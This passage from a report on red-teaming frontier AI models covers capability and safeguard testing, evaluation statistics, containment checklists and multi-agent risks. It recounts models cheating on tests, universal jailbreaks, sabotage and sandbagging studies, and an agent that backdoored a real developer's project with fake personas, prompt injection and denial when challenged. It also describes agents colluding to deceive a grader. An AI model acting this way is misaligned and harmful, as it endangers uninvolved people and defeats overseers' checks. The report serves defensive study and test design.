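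Suppose that testers try only the finished product, and it gives no useful help in 100 attempts. They cannot tell from this result whether the model knows too little to be dangerous or knows a great deal but is blocked by its filters, and the two cases call for different decisions. In the first case, weak safeguards would do little harm for now. In the second, public safety depends on the filters, which the developer could loosen next month to reduce complaints about needless refusals. A thief who stole the model would not have to run them at all.

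The separation matters even more for open-weight models, because their users can leave out the filters and train the model further. Some developers try to build in protection by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning. A capability test of an open-weight model should therefore include an attempt to train the missing knowledge back in.

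A result obtained without safeguards describes what a determined attacker might eventually reach, not what an ordinary customer gets.

### Measuring what the model can do

Testers begin with a specific route to harm and ask which part of it a model could make easier. If they worry about an inexperienced criminal, their prompts should resemble what such a person would type, because an expert's questions already contain much of the answer. They also need to compare the model's results with a baseline, usually human experts or earlier models.

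Question sets are the cheapest method. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, and the best models now outperform them by up to 60%. A high score shows that a model knows the subject, but a would-be weapons maker may lack something else, such as practical skill.

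An uplift study measures more directly how much a model helps people do something dangerous. One group uses an AI model, another uses only the internet, and researchers compare how well they do. AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Even the low end is a large effect, but writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. These studies are also slow and need careful design, so a body can use them for only a few questions.

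AISI tests hacking with "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent must break into a small target system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests a single skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine many.

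### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated computer network in which attacks can be tried safely, to test whether a model can do this. The 32-step, 20-hour attack that The New York Times described takes place on this range. The model starts with access to the network, and the steps run from exploring it to taking it over completely.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

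Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to conclude that the newer one was twice as good. The Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating a success rate from a small sample, gives a 95% range of about 11 to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and 31 to 83% for 6 in 10. These ranges overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two results directly, gives a p-value of 0.37. This means that if both checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

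The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved that range before. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, though the earlier checkpoint had got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers. The newer checkpoint was therefore probably better, but the figures for The Last Ones alone are not enough to establish this or measure the difference.

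To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, a team would need about 42 runs of each model. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that AISI's runs on smaller tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The limit on those runs was half the limit on the range, so doubling the higher figure gives roughly $10,000 for 84 runs, although prices differ between models. For a body with a budget of millions, the days needed to run and check the tests may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

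Counting completed steps also gives more information per run than counting only full successes. A model that regularly reaches step 30 is a more immediate concern than one that stops at step 5, though both would score zero on a pass-or-fail test.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network because it has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against stronger defences. AISI is now building ranges that include monitoring and a live response.

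Some sceptics think the danger was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays their argument that GPT-5.5 performed as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of attacks. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and AISI measures capability without them.

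### How much computing to allow

A model reads and writes text in fragments called tokens. Testers limit how many it can use on a task to control cost, but a low limit can make a capable model look weak. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), models completed The Last Ones only when they had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Many of AISI's smaller cyber tests had used a limit of 2.5 million.

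AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and it rose to 14 hours with 50 million. A minister who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate what the models can do.

Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. So when an agent fails a long task under a tight limit, it may simply have run out of tokens. AISI has tested this relationship only for hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a lot.

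Extra computing helps much less in some subjects than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of large token budgets on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. In advanced mathematics, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, although that test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a set of medical conversations, a far larger increase added 0.3 points. On the smaller hacking tasks, all ten models compared were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

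The researchers also varied whether the model learned that an answer was wrong before it tried again. On a difficult exam covering many academic subjects, repeated attempts raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. Whether a test gives feedback should depend on the threat being tested. Immediate feedback is realistic in a cyber test because a hacker finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic in a chemistry test, because someone following bad advice may find out much later or never.

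A red-team body needs two token budgets. A fixed, relatively low budget allows fair comparison between this year's models and last year's, which is partly why AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens. A much higher budget shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve. AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget at which the average cost per success is lowest. That is a sensible estimate of what a criminal gang would spend, but a foreign intelligence service might pay far more for a single success. AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the limit rises. Until such a standard exists, a report should include the full curve of success against budget and note whether it was still rising at the highest budget tested.

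### Cheating on the tests

Refusals and tight budgets make a model look weaker than it is, while cheating makes it look stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal by a route that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. Models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked computers outside the exercise, and probed the testing software for the answer.

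Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs, without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would be about 11 to 18%, far narrower than ten runs on a cyber range can give. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model matters a great deal.

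In one test, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Asking the model whether it cheated does not solve the problem, because models did not consistently admit to it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not help either, since many cheating actions came with no relevant reasoning. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

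AISI therefore uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff read transcripts before it publishes capability results. AISI knows of no successful cheating that has inflated those results, but the automated monitor misses some cases, so the true rates of cheating are probably higher than the published ones. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Reading transcripts takes time that a short campaign may not have, so a body should plan time for it from the start. It should also check that each task is solvable before giving it to a model.

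### Attacking the safeguards

The testers now switch the safeguards back on and try to get past them, which is called jailbreaking. They may disguise a harmful request, spread it over a long conversation, or use software to generate and try large numbers of prompts. The most valuable result for an attacker is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole class of forbidden requests.

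Capability tests need many runs to estimate an average. A safeguard test depends more on the worst case, because a real attacker will use whichever method works. If 999 attempts fail and the last one yields a universal jailbreak, a success rate of 0.1% would be misleading. AISI instead measures how much expert effort it takes to get past the safeguards.

Some safeguards have become much harder to break. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Two models are too few to establish a trend for the industry, and AISI notes that protection still varies between models. It also found weaknesses in every system it tested.

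GPT-5.5 shows how uneven progress can be. In spring 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn requests to an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that they developed it in six hours. An amateur might need weeks to do what some of the world's most practised attackers did in that time, but only one person has to do it, because anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is public.

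Hours of expert effort will become a less useful measure as attackers automate their search. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers should also record how many queries an attack takes and how much it costs. It would help to know how many of those queries the developer's monitoring would have detected, since a criminal whose account is closed during an attack has a harder job than a government tester with special access.

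### Watching what the model does unprompted

In the tests described so far, a person asks the model for something dangerous. A model might also cause harm on its own initiative. Of these harms, AISI has studied sabotage of safety research most closely. AI companies increasingly use their own models for this research, so a model that secretly sabotaged it could make later models less safe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for this in which the model acts as a coding assistant inside an AI company.

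AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, applied an expanded version of the evaluation to four Anthropic models. Its 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the model's own continued operation. The models completed each task without human help. Other AI models then graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them.

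AISI found no case in which a model started to sabotage the research unprompted. Earlier models had often refused to help with safety work, but the two newest, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, almost never did.

A series of test runs with no misbehaviour rules out only behaviour that is fairly common. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, this chance must fall below 5%, which takes 299 clean runs. Dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number of runs needed at this confidence level.

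| True rate of the behaviour | Clean runs needed to rule it out at 95% confidence | Chance that 300 runs would all be clean anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Almost none |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 97% |

If the behaviour never appeared in one run of each of AISI's 297 scenarios, that would therefore rule out a rate above roughly 1%, and only for situations like the ones tested. A company that ran a model a million times a year could still see 100 cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Repeating a scenario adds little if the model nearly always responds to it in the same way, so the variety of scenarios matters as much as the total number of runs.

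In a more artificial test, AISI gave each model a history in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the work and checked whether the model carried on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless while reasoning otherwise in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why. The test matters most for companies where one model takes over another's unfinished work. It is unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

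The most serious doubt about these results is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. All four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from records of real use when asked to. They may not have noticed during the test itself, or acted differently if they did, but testers cannot assume they were fooled. Hiding the test setting is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

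A model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models can sometimes do this when told to, but that it had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously.

The cheating results are a useful check on the sabotage results. AISI had not designed its hacking tasks to tempt models into breaking the rules, yet they did so in roughly one run in ten. A body that wants to know how a model behaves unprompted should write scenarios for that purpose and also look through the transcripts of all its other tests.

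### Reporting the findings and retesting the fix

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce a weakness: the checkpoint, the active safeguards, the full attack and an estimate of how much skill it takes. The testers should send these details privately as soon as they confirm the weakness, because a fix may take longer than the rest of the campaign. They can withhold their other test questions.

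In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both credited government testers with helping them fix weaknesses, and AISI published an account of its voluntary work with the two companies. Such an acknowledgement carries some weight because the company is admitting to a flaw in its own product, but it does not show that the flaw stayed fixed or that the testers found the most serious one.

Only a retest can show whether a fix works, and the chance to run one is easily lost when a launch is close. After AISI reported the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards. But Digital Watch reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so the public record doesn't confirm that the update worked. An access agreement could prevent this by reserving several days for retesting and requiring the developer to supply the exact configuration it intends to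 release.

The retest should begin with the original attack, continue with variations on it, and give the experts time to look for new attacks. A developer under pressure may block the prompts it has seen without fixing the underlying weakness. The testers should also try some harmless requests, since a filter that blocks legitimate security work is likely to be loosened later.

Even a successful retest does not certify the model as safe, and AISI said in its 2024 account that the science was too new to support such a certification. A press office can easily turn "we found no sabotage in 297 scenarios" into "the government found the model safe". The body can make this harder by reporting the number of runs, the time available and any unverified fixes in the same paragraph as the headline result.

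The result also goes out of date. AISI lists changes that justify another test, including new tools, further training, a longer memory for each conversation, and better software for turning a model into an agent. Outsiders can build such software after the model is released. In late 2024, the best of it raised leading models' success rate on a standard programming benchmark by almost 40% without changing the models.

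## Keeping the tests from harming outsiders

A red-team body that switches off a model's safeguards and lets it act on its own has to protect people who have no part in the test. AISI failed to do so in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations acted against real software developers and organisations over about three days before its staff noticed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week after the discovery, gives a frank account of what went wrong.

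### The incident of July 2026

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the range. It worked inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that kept it away from AISI's other systems. AISI left internet access open so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

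In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted on the live internet, taking 19 such actions by AISI's count. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected cybersecurity customers, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
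| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These rates are a poor basis for ranking the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent pursuing one plan. The rates are more useful for planning. If a later test repeated the July conditions and its runs were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of ten Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action.

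In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with its exercise and found a real open-source project whose name happened to match a word in the range's theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's own network records. Neither developer had any connection with AISI. The agent planned to hide malicious code in one developer's software, wait for an automatic update to carry the code into the simulated network, and then take over a machine there. The plan could not have worked, because the software had no link to the range.

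Over 34 hours, the agent submitted the malicious code together with a working bug fix, invented people to vouch for it, and sent messages and files to the developers. It also planted hidden instructions meant to make other people's AI coding assistants run malicious code, a technique called prompt injection. The Hacker News reports that the code, if accepted, would have compromised anyone working on the project and anyone who later downloaded the finished software.

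A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, rewrote the record of its earlier changes and tried again with a new version. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused the code.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agent opened accounts with six internet services and used services like these to expose an attack server to the public internet. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the attack failed only because of how the agent had set up the server. Agents in four of the Mythos 5 runs also exposed attack tools this way.

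### How AISI found and stopped it

The activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also cut off internal access to its most capable models.

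AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers. It told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached. AISI also began checking old tests for similar behaviour and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by early August, according to iTnews.

AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The discovery was also partly luck, because the alert came from general network monitoring, and an agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

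### Cooperation between separately tested agents

AISI assessed each agent separately, in its own sandbox, but the agents could reach each other through the open internet. One Mythos 5 agent published the login details of a GitHub account it had created so that other agents attempting the same challenge could use it. It later left written instructions on how to coordinate. AISI confirms that subsequent agents found and used this material.

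Some runs affected others, which undermines the usual statistics because the formulas for error margins assume that runs are independent. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore represent fewer than nine separate decisions to go out of bounds. Capability scores could also be inflated if a later agent succeeds using something an earlier one left online.

It also shows a gap in how testers think about isolation. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In July none of the agents tried to break out, because AISI had already given them a way to reach other people and each other. A red-team body should therefore isolate its runs from one another on outside services as well as on its own machines.

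### Why it happened

The agents were trying to complete their task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. This cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents with the correct instructions behaved the same way.

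AISI had not told the agents to avoid outside systems or not to manipulate people. It had been unclear whether models trained to behave well needed these instructions.

Other bodies can learn most from AISI's account of its own decisions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access in cyber tests when models were weaker, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents best equipped to attack outsiders had the loosest restrictions.

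AISI also had recent warnings. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a commentary that praises the report's thoroughness, asks why AISI ran this test without better monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. AISI's study of cheating, which described agents attacking computers outside their exercises, also came out on 21 July. AISI could have postponed the test, even though four days was too little time to redesign a cyber range.

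### What the agents understood

In August AISI could not say when the agent knew that it was acting in the real world. iTnews quotes written reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. According to Obsolete, the agent had earlier ruled out one method of attack because that method would cause real-world harm.

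On 23 October, AISI (2026) returned to the question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examining how far the model's failures to act as intended and respect its limits had contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, and then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful.

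The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, it frequently gave invalid grounds for treating the targets as simulated, and it never made the opposite mistake. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

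The model was right that the targets in these experiments were simulated, but it reached that conclusion on bad grounds. In July, the same kind of reasoning led to attacks on real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. When it restarted the agent from a particular point in the July transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% covers only runs restarted from that point, so it does not contradict the 21% for full runs.

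According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Until someone settles this, a lower rate of misbehavior in a newer model is a weak reason to relax its containment.

### The pause and the promised review

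AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. It described this as a first phase. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

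The riskiest tests therefore stopped for about two months. After similar incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity testing of unreleased models for several weeks, Reuters reported at the end of August. Poor containment can thus leave a government without test results just when new models are arriving.

In August AISI was also planning an independent review by METR, the non-profit evaluator, but the two had not yet agreed its scope. AISI had listed no such review among its publications by 25 November, and its outcome is unconfirmed. For now, the public evidence that the new controls work comes mainly from AISI, whose earlier controls failed.

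### A checklist to complete before a test

AISI's lessons suggest six checks, which a named official should sign off on before the first run. Some of the details below go beyond what AISI has committed to.

1. **Justified internet access.** Write down why the agents need the internet and which sites they must reach. If they only need tools, provide a local copy. The approval should name the models it covers and expire when a more capable one arrives. Somebody should also test the connection itself: in Anthropic's own incidents, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.
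2. **Live monitoring.** Set up software that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens, and have someone on call at night and at weekends. Stage a harmless violation to confirm that the alarm works.
3. **Solvable tasks.** Complete the task by the intended route, in the exact configuration that the agents will face, and read the prompt they will receive.
4. **Stated limits.** Tell the agents which machines and accounts they may use, and forbid them to contact people or services outside the exercise. Enforce the same limits in the network.
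5. **A stop procedure.** Give the person on duty the authority to end every run without asking permission, and rehearse it. The procedure should preserve the records that investigators will need.
6. **Notification of third parties.** Prepare contacts at the main online platforms, the model's developer and the national cybersecurity agency. Decide in advance who will tell the people affected and help them.

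Written limits are the easiest of these controls to add and probably the weakest. The October experiments tested whether Mythos 5 responded to facts about its target, not to an explicit ban, which might have worked better. But in AISI's earlier cheating study, models broke explicit rules. A ban is still worth including because it removes any doubt about whether an action was allowed.

Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A live monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might accept the agent's claim that a stranger is part of the exercise. The monitor should also check where the traffic goes and which accounts the agent is using, whatever explanation the agent gives.

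Even Britain was still developing its arrangements for the people affected. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would draw up procedures for containing incidents involving AI agents and supporting victims, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A red-team body should write its own procedure without waiting for a national one.

### Realism against containment

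AISI had a serious reason for giving its agents the same internet access as a human attacker, since a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. For instance, an agent that cannot look up a newly published software flaw may fail at an attack it could carry out in real life. AISI also argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before developers widely deploy more capable models.

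But the developers on GitHub had not agreed to take part, and involving them did not serve the test's purpose. AISI had allowed internet access for downloading tools, and a local collection of tools would have met that need with little loss of realism.

AISI's later work also weakens the claim that only a live test could have revealed the problem. The researchers reproduced the behaviour in a simulation, although in August they knew what to simulate only because they had seen the real incident. But by 28 September, AISI had published results, obtained entirely from simulations, on unsanctioned supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

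Testers can restrict an agent's internet access without cutting it off entirely. They can permit a short list of websites or build copies of the sites an attacker would use, and consenting staff can play the strangers an agent might try to manipulate. Copies take work to build and keep current, and a model may notice that they are fake. A list of permitted sites takes less work, but it offers little protection if one of those sites lets users post messages, since the July agents used GitHub both to attack a developer and to communicate.

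A body could measure what it loses by restricting access if it tests an older model with both full and restricted access and compares the scores. If the scores barely differ, full access adds little for that model, though a stronger model might benefit more from it. Even this comparison needs live monitoring, because the evidence that other models behave safely is limited. The five other models in the July exercise took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but even if those runs were independent, that result rules out only a combined rate above about 7%.

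It is better to block internet access by default and require a specific reason for each exception, which is now AISI's policy.

### Securing the testers' access to models

A government tester may have access to a helpful-only version of an unreleased model, and anyone who steals the tester's login details could get the same access.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, studied the problem with 39 experts. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, while evaluators lack the information they need for a good test. They identify seven kinds of security risk:

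- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- compromised login credentials;
- access that persists when it should have ended.

The framework rates these risks separately for six types of access, from sending the model questions to inspecting its internal workings, its training data or the computers it runs on. This is more useful than a single security standard for all evaluators, because a team that only needs to send questions should not have to meet the same requirements as one that handles the model's internal files. The first team should not receive those files either.

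Hurel and colleagues then match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. They draw on established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, setting an end date for that access, and assuming that an intruder will get in. They also want evaluators and developers to agree on common terms for levels of access, so that they don't have to write each new contract from scratch.

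The study covers private evaluators and independent researchers working on closed models. Google supported the project, though the views are the authors' own. The authors describe their severity ratings as indicative. A government body would need to add its own threats, because having both unreleased models and classified knowledge about weapons makes it a more attractive target for foreign spies.

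Time limits on access can be hard to apply because a red-team body may want to return to an old model months later to retest a fix or make a comparison. Renewing access for each campaign would allow this without leaving a permanent login in place.

In the July incident, an agent under test published the login details of accounts it had created. An agent could do the same with a developer's access key if it found one on its machine, so testers should keep such keys on a separate system that forwards the agent's requests to the model without revealing them.

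## Extending the tests to multi-agent systems

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share resources or act on each other's output. AI companies already sell such systems. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same task in parallel, and Claude Code, a programming tool that hands parts of a job to subordinate agents. Epoch AI expects these systems to become more common because dividing up work saves more time as tasks get longer. It also expects that the agents will often have to coordinate, and that developers will train them to do so. Testing one of these agents alone does not show a government team how a group of them will behave.

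### Why results for one agent do not add up

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs when it works alone. If 100 such agents work independently, the chance that at least one breaks a rule is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,200 agents, at least one failure is almost certain.

Checking the connections between agents is harder still. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and 719,400 for 1,200. A team that spent one minute on each pair in the larger group would need almost 500 days without a break, and it would still miss any failure that involves three agents.

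The 63% figure is also correct only if the agents fail independently. They don't if they can read each other's messages, or if they are copies of one model, since a trick that works on one may work on all of them. The table compares three groups of 100 agents, where each agent has a 1% failure rate when tested alone. In the last row, any agent that breaks a rule posts its method on a shared message board, and 90% of the others copy it.

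| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of agents that fail | Average number when anything goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Identical copies that always fail together | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Independent at first, then copied through the board | 63% | 57 | 90 |

A test of a single agent would produce the same 1% in all three cases.

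### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. Each model followed the rules it had learned, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

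Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they could all do better by cooperating. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, to include the overuse of a shared resource as well as open hostility. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that creates a conflict on purpose. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, and watched them for four hours. None of the copies knew about the others at first. A government team could easily adapt this design. It can show what agents do in a conflict, but not how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers built the contradiction into the task.

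Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, for example between pricing programs that should be competing. A red-team body should worry most about agents that are supposed to check each other, because a reviewing agent that helps a coding agent hide a mistake removes the protection it was meant to provide. Collusion can also arise within a team of agents that is meant to cooperate, if some members pursue their own aim. *Colosseum* (2026) covers how to audit for this kind of collusion.

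Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion could get worse. If they are right, a team with a small budget should start with conflict and collusion. The driving experiment weakly supports this choice because it used an old model, GPT-3.5, and the two copies had no chance to agree on a rule first.

How well current agents cooperate seems to depend on the model and the setting. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the Anthropic research, reports that one of the tests gave 45 agents a shared forum. It describes agents that lack a clear hierarchy and delegate work easily but do not treat other agents as peers with their own goals. A month earlier, agents at OpenAI had organised themselves much more effectively.

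### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a hacking test. Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's report, two of its staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

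In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and capture a flag, as in AISI's smaller hacking tasks. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. But they all installed software from the same internal store, a product called Artifactory, where an agent could create folders that the others could see.

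On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help by writing its message as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages the same way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up mailboxes, gave each other assignments and agreed on ways to pause or veto an action. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

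Much of this effort rested on the agents' mistaken belief that an automated grader would read their transcripts. They had quickly worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks, but they concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that the grader would reject flags obtained that way. Although OpenAI ran no such check, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader, which led them to Hugging Face in search of information about it.

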